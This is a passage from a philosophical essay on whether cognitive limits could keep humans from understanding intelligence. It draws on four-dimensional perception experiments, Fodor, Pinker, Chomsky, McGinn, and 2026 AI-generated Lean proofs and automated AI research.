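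A player might go forward 5 cells, turn right, go 4, turn up, go 6, turn hot and go 3. When she turns right, the stretch that was behind her ends up on her right, and her later turns leave it there. The other stretches work the same way, so at the end the entrance is 5 cells to the right, 4 up, 6 towards hot and 3 behind. She can then aim at it by solving one flat triangle at a time, turning about 121 degrees to the right, 34 degrees up and 40 degrees towards hot. A player who makes only the turns needed to follow these corridors therefore has to remember just four numbers and their directions. Aflalo and Graziano argue that no simple trick could work because turning mixes the dimensions together, but these turns mix them in a very orderly way.

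Nobody knows whether any of the players did this. In their last ten mazes of each kind, two of the five were slightly more accurate in four dimensions than in three. That would be odd if they were relying on spatial intuition, but ten mazes are too few to support much of a conclusion.

Later experimenters tried to rule out such tricks. In an experiment described by Ogmen and colleagues, Ambinder and colleagues (2009) used virtual reality to show four adults the four-dimensional counterparts of tetrahedra. The viewers saw each shape as a succession of three-dimensional slices, much as Abbott's square saw the sphere. People can learn a shape from slices in more familiar settings too. *PySlice* (Flicker, 2004), a note on software written for Wang's experiments, describes a task in which people explored a hidden quadrilateral by moving a narrow gap across it.

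Ambinder's participants judged distances and angles with little practice and no feedback, so they had less chance to discover a trick by trial and error. Their answers were far from random, with the true values accounting for between 29 and 81 per cent of the variation, depending on the person and the task.

Wang, who had worked on that study, later cautioned that people might be able to judge distances and angles without representing the whole four-dimensional shape, because distance is a one-dimensional property and an angle is a two-dimensional one. In 2014 she asked three adults to judge hyper-volume, the four-dimensional equivalent of volume, and their answers again correlated with the correct values. Another researcher, A. U. Frank, questioned whether even this task required a four-dimensional representation. Wang replied that the result was stronger evidence than the earlier study's,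 but Ogmen and colleagues still consider the problem of lower-dimensional cues unsolved.

Miwa and colleagues (2018) gave 12 people up to three hours to explore a hypercube by changing their point of view. Eight of them then visited at least 70 per cent of the checkpoints in a four-dimensional space. In a second test, people saw several views of a hypercube with differently coloured sides and had to say, for instance, which colour was opposite green. Seven of the 12 did well. But people could also find the answer by elimination, because two opposite sides never appear in the same view, just as you can't see opposite faces of a die at once.

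The more recent *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (He, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found that people in virtual reality could tell whether a hypercube was moving rigidly or changing shape. The earlier experiments used small groups, mainly of college students, and Ogmen and colleagues think it's possible that only some people can learn to handle four dimensions.

It is still unclear what people saw. In a pilot for the 2023 study, He and colleagues moved the corners of a hypercube out of place. They found that when the distortions were large enough, people stopped seeing a four-dimensional object and saw several connected three-dimensional ones. This suggests the undistorted hypercube had looked different to them in some way. But *A Live Experience of Four-Dimensional Structure*, an article in the journal *Perception*, reports that a flat outline of a hypercube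 can switch between as many as 28 three-dimensional interpretations. Perhaps viewers get a series of three-dimensional glimpses and learn how they fit together.

Ogmen and colleagues compare this with experiments in which people wore goggles that turned the world upside down. With practice, the wearers could ride a bicycle through city streets, but the world generally still looked upside down to them. People might likewise become good at four-dimensional tasks without ever being able to picture four dimensions.

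The argument about human limits doesn't depend much on which explanation is right. If the maze players learned to picture a fourth dimension, our inability to do so, the standard example of a fixed mental limit, isn't fixed. If they used arithmetic, they found their way around a space they couldn't picture.

### Grasp and access

Vlerick and Boudry have a general account of how this is possible. A theory gives us representational access to something if it describes that thing correctly, so that it would have been false if the thing had been different. Psychological grasp is a relation between a person and a theory, and the theory needn't be true. Medieval astronomers had an excellent grasp of Ptolemy's system, which wrongly has the sun going round the Earth.

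Quantum mechanics is the opposite case. A particle can be in a state that physicists describe as being in two places at once, and perhaps nobody will ever make intuitive sense of that. Physicists can still use Schrödinger's equation to describe how particles behave. Mathematicians similarly calculate with infinity without being able to imagine an infinite space. If these theories are correct, people can know about things they don't intuitively grasp.

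The fourth dimension is an especially clear example because we cannot picture it at all, yet we know about it in detail. Failing to picture something means lacking a psychological grasp of it, but we can still have representational access to it.

Access does take more than having the right symbols on a page. Someone who copied out the glove equations without knowing what the letters stood for would not learn any geometry from doing so. Vlerick and Boudry require a connected set of ideas that bears on the facts, and one sign of having it is being able to answer new questions. For example, anyone who understands the equations for the glove's rotation can work out that a bystander would see most of the glove disappear, even though the equations don't explicitly describe what a bystander would see.

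Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of confusing access with grasp. When he describes the problem of consciousness, he says that the head spins and that bizarre theories loom. This describes bafflement well but doesn't show that the true theory is out of reach. They also point out that he accepts that humans have access to modern physics, however strange it seems, so by his own standard bafflement is not enough for closure.

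This seems right about the passages they quote, but McGinn doesn't rely only on bafflement. In his 1989 paper, he argues that we don't have access to the concept we would need to connect consciousness to the brain, because neither looking inward nor studying the brain could give it to us. Vlerick and Boudry also say they have shown only that McGinn's case for closure fails, not that nothing is beyond human understanding.

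Our grasp of an idea can also improve with time. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who observed that the ideas that the Earth moves, that microscopic organisms can kill and that solid objects are mostly empty space were once as counterintuitive as anything in quantum mechanics.

People sometimes picture part of a thing and calculate the rest. The Azimuth blog post *4-Dimensional Cross-Polytope* (2025) describes how its writer calms himself on sleepless nights by visualising a four-dimensional shape. He starts with two interlocking tetrahedra, one yellow and one red, and imagines the yellow one moving "up" into the fourth dimension and the red one moving "down".

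The corners of the two tetrahedra are the corners of a single cube, coloured alternately. If the cube has sides of length 1, corners of the same colour are √2 apart, and each yellow corner is only 1 away from the three nearest red ones. If the two colours are then moved 1 apart in the fourth dimension, that shorter distance becomes, by Pythagoras's theorem, √(1² + 1²) = √2. Each corner is now equally far from six of the other seven, and the shape is one of Schläfli's six. It's hard to say whether someone who does this is picturing four dimensions, or picturing three and remembering a number for the fourth.

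### Having something to extend

A defender of closure can accept all this and say that the fourth dimension was an easy case. People already understood one, two and three dimensions and used lists of numbers to describe positions. They only had to make the lists longer and add a term to Pythagoras's theorem. Even Schläfli, whose results nobody could have guessed, was reasoning about lengths and angles, which he had understood since childhood. A closed domain might offer no such starting point. We have no series of simpler cases to extend into an explanation of how a brain produces consciousness, and we may not even know what sort of concept to look for.

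The defender can add that mathematicians defined four-dimensional space themselves, so it is unsurprising that they can discover things about it. But we may not have the terms to specify how nature works.

This is a good reply, and it shows that our success with the fourth dimension tells us little about whether we can understand everything. But it also abandons the original argument, which was that since the fourth dimension is beyond us, other things may be too. The defender now says that we could understand the fourth dimension all along. Other things may still be beyond us, but the fourth dimension is no longer a reason to think so.

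It is also hard to tell in advance whether a subject offers a starting point. Quantum mechanics relies heavily on complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Italian mathematicians introduced these numbers in the sixteenth century to help solve cubic equations. A physicist in 1800 who wondered what matter was ultimately like would have had no reason to think the square root of −1 was a clue. So being unable to see where to begin on a question is weak evidence that there is nowhere to begin.

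A starting point is not always enough, either. McGinn imagines thinkers who can conceive of gaps between objects but not inside them. Their idea of a gap between objects is an obvious starting point, but he stipulates that they can never use it to conceive of gaps inside objects. Humans did manage to extend their existing ideas to a fourth dimension. Whether they could do the same in another subject depends on that subject and the ideas it requires, and we can't learn much about either from being unable to picture the answer.

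## Whether the limits can be overcome

People learned to reason about four-dimensional space using coordinates and algebra, which nobody is born knowing. So when someone claims that a theory is beyond the human mind, it matters whether they mean the mind alone or the mind aided by paper, computers and other people.

### Limits that could have been otherwise

A limit is contingent if it depends on something that could change, such as the present state of knowledge. Newton could not have discovered general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, because it relies on a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann worked out only in the 1850s. A limit can also depend on tools and institutions. Nobody can forecast next week's weather by thought alone, but meteorologists can with satellites, supercomputers and agreements between countries to share measurements. Or a limit can depend on human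 biology, in which case other brains, or altered human ones, might not have it.

McGinn accepts that closure depends on biology, since he defines it relative to a kind of mind. He and his critics disagree about the role of knowledge and tools. His definition refers to the concept-forming procedures available to a mind, and it is unclear whether ours include long division on paper. If they include only what a brain can do unaided, much of modern science may be closed to us, yet we have it anyway. If they include every tool people might ever invent, closure would be a serious obstacle, but nobody could establish it by studying the brain alone.

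In *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2010) argues that scientists can never be certain that a failure is permanent. Even a mathematical proof that something is impossible is only as good as its assumptions. The Coleman–Mandula theorem, for example, restricts how certain symmetries in physics can combine. Physicists found a loophole in its assumptions, which led to a large body of research on supersymmetry. A proof that humans could never understand intelligence would need much shakier assumptions about what people can do with every future tool.

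### What each tool does

In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argue that McGinn and his allies focus on the limits of a single, unaided brain, whereas people have a large and growing set of tools for extending their minds and can combine them in endless ways. Some of these tools do more than others to counter cognitive closure.

Writing mainly makes up for a weak memory. Most people cannot multiply 6,837 by 4,259 in their heads, although it takes only sixteen single-digit multiplications, none harder than 8 × 9, and some addition. The hard part is remembering the intermediate results, and a ten-year-old who writes them down can do the calculation.

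A good notation can also help people combine ideas. Anyone who writes 2³ = 8, 2² = 4 and 2¹ = 2 can see that each number is half the one before, and can continue the series to 2⁰ = 1 and 2⁻¹ = ½. Multiplying 2 by itself "minus one times" makes no sense, but once people can write 2⁻¹ they can ask what it should equal. McGinn imagines thinkers who can't combine the idea of a gap with the idea of being inside something. A notation that let them write the two side by side might have helped them. McGinn could stipulate that they would find the result meaningless, but people have often learned to use an expression before they understood it.

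Instruments turn things we cannot sense into things we can, as a Geiger counter turns radiation into clicks. They supply missing facts, but McGinn worries that no fact about the brain would give us the concept we need to understand consciousness. We also cannot build every instrument we might want. For example, physicists think particles called gravitons carry gravity, but Hossenfelder cites a calculation that a detector the size of Jupiter would not register a single one in the lifetime of the universe, and that any improvement would make the detector collapse into a black hole.

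Metaphors let people think about something strange in terms of something familiar, and Boudry and colleagues point out that one metaphor can build on another. To explain how the planets stay in orbit, Newton imagined firing a cannonball from a high mountain. A faster ball lands further away, and one that is fast enough never lands, because the ground curves away beneath it as quickly as it falls. Once orbits were familiar, Ernest Rutherford could compare the atom to a solar system, with electrons circling the nucleus. The comparison is wrong in important ways, but it gives physics students somewhere to start before they replace it with quantum mechanics. With experience, physicists can often sense what sort of result to expect before doing a detailed calculation.

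Much of this improves psychological grasp, which a builder could do without. Metaphors matter more to the argument when they lead someone to a true theory that nobody would otherwise have proposed.

People can also divide the work. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the 2012 discovery of a particle called the Higgs boson, but Boudry and colleagues say that the scientific community as a whole does. This is possible because different people can understand different parts of the work. If a theory depended on one idea that no human could form, adding people would not help, just as a thousand rats would do no better than one in the prime-number maze.

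Adding researchers can overcome a bias that makes an idea unlikely to occur to anyone, but not closure, which makes the idea impossible to reach. Suppose each researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting on the idea during a career. One researcher will almost certainly fail, but if a million try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. If each researcher's chance is zero, the chance that any of the million succeeds is also zero.

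The most drastic option is to change the brain itself. Hossenfelder thinks that evolution or design could improve it, but that it is far from clear whether the improvement could continue without limit. Perhaps people could improve brains without the theory of intelligence they were unable to find, just as farmers bred better cattle for thousands of years without a theory of genetics. McGinn could accept all this, because people with sufficiently different brains would no longer have the kind of mind he was writing about.

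### A wall or a swamp

Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. Some of them reported that the local apes had evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and so could never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics. They were wrong, even though human biology has not changed significantly since. The story is a good reason to distrust any argument that reasons directly from what our ancestors needed to what we can never know. But we can't conclude from this or other success stories that every limit will be overcome.

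Boudry and colleagues also doubt that a sharp boundary separates the questions we can answer from those we can't. If science has limits, they expect that when we reach them, each advance will take more effort than the last, but further progress will never become impossible.

But a swamp can keep a traveller from her destination as surely as a wall can. Suppose she walks one mile on the first day, half a mile on the second, a quarter of a mile on the third, and so on. She never stops, but she will never get more than two miles from where she started, so she can't reach a destination three miles away. If she instead walks 1 mile, then ½, then ⅓, then ¼, and so on, she passes the three-mile mark on the eleventh day and will eventually cover any distance. Likewise, if scientific progress slows without stopping, whether it ever reaches a particular theory can depend on how quickly it slows. Nobody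 knows how quickly that is for science in general, let alone for the study of intelligence.

Boudry and colleagues want to shift the burden of proof to anyone who calls a question a permanent mystery. That person should have to show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring us any closer to an answer. This is a fair demand to make of McGinn, who has written that human intelligence will never unravel the mind–body problem. It is less fair to someone who says only that we *may* be unable to understand intelligence, because that claim requires only that human inquiry could come to an abrupt end, which Boudry and colleagues admit they cannot completely rule out.

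### A person with enough paper

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch gives an argument from the theory of computation that would rule out closure if it worked. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine modelled on a person calculating with pencil and paper. He proved that one such machine, a universal machine, could do the work of any other if given a description of it. As far as anyone knows, a universal machine with enough time and memory could carry out any computation that a physical device can.

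The rules of a universal machine are simple enough for a person to follow, so a person with unlimited paper and patience could carry out any computation. If thinking is a kind of computation, as Deutsch believes, this includes whatever an alien genius's brain does when it thinks of an explanation and checks it. The alien might be faster and have a better memory, but people can make up for those differences with machines, so no explanation would be beyond us in principle.

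Boudry and colleagues make a similar comparison between an adding machine, which can only add, and a universal computer, which can do any task that doesn't require infinite resources. They suggest that other animals may be like the adding machine, while people, with their culture and tools, may be like the computer.

This requires enormous patience. At one step a second, a person would take about 32 billion years to do a computation of 10¹⁸ steps, more than twice the age of the universe. The largest supercomputers can do that many steps in about a second. Deutsch expects people to use computers, so this doesn't refute his argument, but it does mean that in practice the argument is about people and their machines. A hunter-gatherer with a stick and plenty of sand had the same abilities in principle, but could not have used them to finish a computation this long.

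Carrying out a procedure is also different from understanding it. The philosopher John Searle illustrated this in 1980 with a man who knows no Chinese but sits in a room and follows a rule book for answering Chinese questions. His answers are perfect, but he has no idea what they mean. Critics have replied that the whole system of man, book and room might understand Chinese even if the man does not. Either way, a person who worked through the alien's thoughts by hand could reach a correct explanation without understanding it.

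She would also need the alien's program. She could try every possible program, starting with the shortest, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings of 100 binary digits, which is roughly the length of a twelve-letter word in a computer file. Testing them at a rate of 10¹⁸ a second would take about 40,000 years, and each additional digit doubles the number of strings. She would also need some way to recognise the right program.

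A home computer from the 1980s, with unlimited memory added, could also run any program, but nobody would expect it to discover quantum theory by itself. Deutsch thinks people are different because they can create explanations by making guesses and criticising them. He may be right that this ability has no limit, but Turing's mathematics does not prove this claim about human creativity.

### Whether tools change the way we think

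The physicist David Wolpert doubts that tools free us from the forms of thought we started with. In a 2022 essay, *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?*, he suggests that human language is powerful but severely limited. People express mathematics in language too, as finite strings of symbols, so it may share the same limits. Computers also work on such strings. Perhaps our inventions extend the forms of thought we already have, and there are other forms we cannot even imagine.

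The idea that some knowledge is beyond human understanding is hard to argue against, because nobody can describe what we might be missing. But it threatens machine intelligence less than it threatens knowledge in general. Any program that runs on a digital computer is a finite string of symbols, so if an intelligent program is possible, people already have a notation for writing it down. They might still lack the general principles that explain why it works, which a theory of intelligence would have to provide.

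Some limits apply to every thinker, and better tools cannot remove them. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that such limits hold for any physical device that observes, predicts or remembers, whatever the laws of physics. Even in a deterministic universe, no device could predict the whole future without error. But the proof gives no particular reason to think that the principles of intelligence are among the things a device cannot infer.

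### Proofs that nobody has grasped

Until recently, tools mostly helped people store, measure and calculate. AI systems can now also propose ideas. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced on 372 mathematical problems. The model's success matters here because mathematicians can sometimes verify such a result before anyone understands it.

They do this with Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the basic axioms. A person still has to check that the theorem in the code is the one they care about, but for many theorems this means reading only a few lines, while the proof may be thousands of lines long.

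In *On mass-produced math*, written four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that 42 per cent of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof. (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower count, 127 of the 372 problems, or 34 per cent.) At that point nobody had confirmed that the theorems in the code matched the original problems. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. It had given the model about 4,000 problems altogether and did not say which of the others the model had failed to solve.

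Errors soon appeared among the results without Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). All three came from a group that had no Lean proofs, as the blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half of the results that Lean has not checked, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre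 errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Even a valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example using the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a bad proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the factorization gives −1. When they asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof of the theorem, although the written proof was still wrong.

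Bastounis and colleagues found less obvious mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean code requires five and reaches its weaker result by a different method. They say the Lean code doesn't show that the paper is right, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* later reported that Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

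If an AI system offered us a theory of intelligence, it might give us a design that worked and a plausible explanation that had little to do with why it worked. Building the machine would show whether the design worked, but not whether the explanation was correct.

A more extreme case came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* puts the proof at roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any human to digest. Several independent checkers accepted it, and the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's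 Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which he admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics surrounding the argument.

So people can have very good reason to believe a theorem even if nobody has followed its proof from beginning to end, and someone may follow it later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through another AI proof, one of OpenAI's October results, which proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge expects others to simplify his own proof too.

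The proofs are better evidence against some kinds of limit than others. They show that machines can get round the limits of human memory and patience, and suggest that machines can also make connections people would be unlikely to make. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says one of his favourite techniques turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

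But the technique was Sauer's, and the questions were in terms that mathematicians already understood. Alpöge's code relies directly only on the Mathlib library, so everything in it is built from definitions that people can read. None of this shows that a machine could give us a concept we can't form ourselves. If the theory of intelligence needed such a concept, we might not be able to state the theorem for Lean to check. We could still test the theory by checking its predictions or by building a machine from it.

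### Using AI to find the theory of AI

A less capable AI system might be enough to help people discover how to build a more capable one. This would be circular only if they needed the more capable system to discover how to build it. Engineers often use a crude tool to make a better one. A compiler, for instance, is a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a processor. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language that it translates. It can't translate itself before it exists, so they first write a simple compiler in another language, use it to translate a better one, and then use that one to translate its successors. Each step uses only what earlier steps have produced, so the process isn't circular.

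The steps might still become too small to reach the goal, like the traveller's half miles and quarter miles. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on their progress in automating their own research. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Anthropic said that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

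These gains are rapid, but the companies measured how much work their systems do, and engineers can improve a system without learning why it works. Looking for a theory of intelligence is also not a well-defined task, since nobody knows what the theory would look like.

Success in mathematics may not carry over either. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming. Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, is more confident that it will, arguing that the methods should work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. That may be true of improving AI, because engineers can measure whether a new system does better than the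 last. It is less clear how they would test whether an explanation of the system's intelligence was correct and general.

If an AI system found a theory of intelligence that people could not find themselves, that would also count against the claim that builders need the theory. Engineers would have built the system before anyone had the theory, and it would have outperformed every human scientist on one of the hardest problems in science. The system might still lack other human abilities, so it would not necessarily amount to machine intelligence. But it would be hard to maintain that those abilities could not also be built without the theory.

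## Whether intelligence is one of the closed domains

Someone who proved that certain domains are closed to humans would still have to show that intelligence is one of them. People might never understand consciousness, for example, but still work out how a system diagnoses an illness or plans a journey. Fodor argues that science has failed to explain everyday reasoning, while Chomsky says the same of ordinary conversation and McGinn of consciousness. Of these, everyday reasoning is the closest to intelligence.

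### Fodor on everyday reasoning

If a friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, even if you are certain that she would never hurt you. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, uses this example to show that a reflex has no access to what a person believes. He thinks perception is more sophisticated than a reflex but cut off from beliefs in much the same way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even after you have measured them. Fodor attributes perception to what he calls modules, which he compares to special-purpose computers with their own databases. Thinking, by contrast, can draw on anything a person knows.

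A lot of thinking is abduction, or reasoning to the best explanation. Suppose a woman comes home and finds the kitchen floor wet. The chairs are on the table and the room smells of lemon. She remembers that it is Thursday and concludes that the cleaner has been. The day matters only because she believes that the cleaner comes on Thursdays. Then she remembers a text message saying that the cleaner is ill. Now she thinks of last night's argument with her son and wonders if he mopped the floor as an apology.

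In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor calls this kind of reasoning isotropic, meaning that any belief may turn out to bear on any other. A machine that checked every combination of beliefs for relevance would soon be overwhelmed. An adult probably has far more than 100,000 beliefs, but even 100,000 form about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ sets of three. Checking a million sets a second would take more than five years, while the woman needs a few seconds.

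Fodor's other difficulty is that the worth of a belief depends on the whole system of beliefs, a property he calls Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A visit from the cleaner would explain the water, the chairs and the smell. A leaking dishwasher would explain only the water, so the woman would need other explanations for the rest. But the sentence "The dishwasher leaked" is no more complicated than "The cleaner came", so she can't tell from the sentences alone which explanation is simpler overall.

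This is a problem for computers as Fodor conceives of them, because they work on the form of sentences. Given "If it is Thursday, the cleaner comes" and "It is Thursday", a program can derive "The cleaner comes" by matching shapes, without using the meaning of "cleaner". Fodor says you can see a sentence's structure, like a word's spelling, by looking at the sentence alone. Judging simplicity requires looking at other beliefs too. A program could treat everything the woman believes as one gigantic sentence, but then it would have to process all of it every time she wondered about something.

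*Yes, it does*, a reply to Fodor, treats relevance and these global properties as separate problems. A machine might well solve one and not the other. For instance, it might find every fact that bears on the wet floor but still judge poorly which explanation is simplest.

### A missing theory or an unreachable one

Fodor jokingly proposed a "first law of the nonexistence of cognitive science": the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. Wilson (2004) words the law more strongly in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, saying that the more global the process, the less *chance* anyone has of understanding it. Only Wilson's version is a prediction, since Fodor's describes what psychologists had managed to explain by 1983 and later work could make it false.

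Fodor's predictions were cautious. In the 1983 book, he thought the limits of modules were likely to be the limits of what we could understand about the mind, given anything like the theories then available. In the introduction to *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he wrote of the state of cognitive science that "perhaps somebody will fix it eventually", but he did not expect this to happen soon or with existing tools. He advised waiting on abduction until someone had a good idea, which suggests he did not rule out that a human could have one.

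So Fodor claims only that the theory is missing. The book that contains the first law also argues that human thought is bounded, but he never says that abduction lies outside those bounds.

Fodor was harsher about artificial intelligence. Sutherland (2001) reports in *A defining light in the darkness of the mind*, a review of the later book, that Fodor found it "scandalous" that classical AI could not simulate routine common sense. He thought even less of connectionist networks, the forerunners of today's neural networks, calling them "simply hopeless". If he was right, and if builders need a theory of abduction, they were stuck in 2000. They would remain stuck for ever only if nobody could ever find the theory, and he gives no argument that nobody could.

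### Pinker's reply

In *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), Pinker argues that Fodor overrates people and underrates computers. Many of Fodor's examples of abduction, such as the discovery that metals need not be solid, come from the history of science. Thousands of scientists made such discoveries over centuries, with the help of instruments, journals and critics. A person using common sense has one brain and a few seconds, and often gets things wrong.

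Fodor had anticipated this objection, but he answered only that the structure of human cognition was unlikely to have changed radically a few hundred years ago. As Pinker points out, this misses the point, which was about the difference between one mind and the whole of science. Pinker is right that psychologists don't have to explain how a single brain could do the work of the Royal Society, but they still have to explain how the woman in the kitchen connected a wet floor to her son.

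Fodor's own everyday example is weaker. He says that a forecast of no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago, but not a plan to drive there. Pinker replies that even the stupidest program would check the wind before sailing and not before driving. That is true, but only because a programmer would have written a rule that wind matters to sailing. Nobody would think to write a rule that connects wet floors with family arguments.

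Computers also have ways to avoid searching everything. Pinker's example is a search engine, which indexes the web in advance so it can find relevant pages without rereading the whole web. For the mind, he prefers a constraint network, in which many simple units push each other's scores up or down until the network settles.

A very small one could handle the first part of the kitchen example with two units, one for "the cleaner came" and one for "the dishwasher leaked". Each clue adds 1 to every explanation it supports. The wet floor supports both, while the chairs and the smell support only the cleaner, so the cleaner starts with 3 and the dishwasher with 1. The explanations then compete: in each round, a unit's new score is its support minus its rival's last score, with a minimum of 0. After one round the cleaner has 3 − 1 = 2 and the dishwasher has 0. After the second the cleaner is back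 at 3, and the scores stop changing.

Adding the text message reduces the cleaner's support by 4. The cleaner falls to 0 and the dishwasher soon rises to 1. Each unit responds only to the units it is connected to, but the result depends on all the clues together. Fodor thought a computer working locally could not do this.

The network still gives the wrong answer, because the dishwasher didn't put the chairs on the table. The son is a better explanation, but the network has no unit for him. Something would have to add a unit and to pick out the argument from everything else the woman knows about her family. Pinker says that experience, deduction and innate tuning can set the connections in a network, and that overlapping content can connect distant beliefs. For instance, liquid mercury might remind someone of water, which is liquid only at certain temperatures, and so suggest that other metals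 can melt. This idea is sensible, but it doesn't yet explain how people find the right reminder.

Pinker also suggests that people get by on heuristics, or rules of thumb. Fodor had objected that choosing the right heuristic takes abduction. If you can't tell whether to invest in potato futures, you could follow Jones's advice, but deciding whether to trust Jones about potatoes may be just as hard. Pinker answers that Fodor assumes people choose reliably, when real investors often don't. He points to the dot-com bubble, when people bought shares because a brother-in-law recommended them or a stranger on the telephone sounded confident.

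Pinker concedes that every current model of the mind may eventually fail. He claims only that Fodor has found no reason in principle why computational models must fail, and he seems to be right about this. Wilson, who doesn't want to defend Pinker's evolutionary psychology, also complains that Fodor never makes clear what a global property is and argues largely without experimental evidence. For example, Fodor says that preferring simple theories is part of being rational, but as Wilson observes, that doesn't show that people actually prefer them.

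### Chomsky on ordinary conversation

Chomsky thinks linguists have learned a good deal about what speakers know of their language, but that how speakers use this knowledge may be a mystery. In a 1959 review of the psychologist B. F. Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*, he considered what someone might say in front of a painting. Skinner could explain the remark "Dutch" as a response to something about the picture. But the viewer might instead say that it clashes with the wallpaper, that it is hanging too low, or that she thought her host liked abstract work. People constantly say new things that suit the occasion without being dictated by it.

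Chomsky calls this the creative aspect of language use, and traces the idea to Descartes. In 1637 Descartes wrote that a machine might be made to utter words, but could never arrange them to give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it. Language models now do this on almost any subject, so his prediction about machines has failed.

Chomsky could reply that language models do not explain what puzzles him, which is that nothing forces a speaker to say one thing rather than another. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one with the help of random numbers. A speaker who chooses to mention the wallpaper doesn't seem to be doing that. But this is the same mystery of free choice that he finds in voluntary action. An intelligent machine has to give sensible answers, but it doesn't have to be free to give different ones.

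Chomsky's criticisms of machine learning are mostly about explanation. *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a 2023 *New York Times* essay he wrote with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, contrasts predicting that an apple will fall when you open your hand with explaining why it falls. It argues that people look for explanations, while systems like ChatGPT find patterns in data and cannot distinguish the possible from the impossible. Chomsky has also said that such systems reveal nothing about human language because they would learn languages impossible for humans as easily as real ones.

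Kallini and colleagues tested that last claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small language models on English and on versions of English altered in unnatural ways. In one version, the marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural came four words after the verb, a counting rule much like the invented ones in Moro's experiment. The models learned the altered versions less efficiently than English. *Anything Goes?* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 12 languages and found that a small model could mostly tell real languages from impossible ones. So Chomsky was wrong, at least about these small models, that it makes no difference to them whether a language is possible for humans, but their preference for human languages seems weaker than ours.

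Even if Chomsky's criticism of language models were entirely right, it would show only that a language model isn't a theory of language, which its makers may not have wanted. Chomsky often quotes Turing's remark that the question whether machines can think is "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and compares the question to asking whether submarines swim. He treats it as a choice about how to use a word, so he is unlikely to support an argument that we can't build intelligent machines.

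### McGinn on consciousness

McGinn argues that consciousness is a closed domain, and he does so at more length than Fodor or Chomsky do for any particular domain. His argument about the limits of introspection doesn't carry over to intelligence, because we can find out whether a system can prove a theorem without looking inside it.

In a recent essay in *Limits of Intelligence*, McGinn sets out an argument, suggested to him by reading Nagel, that some facts can be known only by creatures with a similar point of view. By this argument, we are "cognitively closed to bat experience" because we will never know what it is like to find our way by echoes, though we can know all about a bat's brain. Engineers have built sonar without knowing what echolocation feels like, because they only needed to understand how to detect objects by their echoes.

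Closure about consciousness would matter more if intelligence required consciousness. Perhaps nobody can follow a difficult proof without being conscious of why each step works. A theory of intelligence would then be incomplete, because it would lack an account of consciousness.

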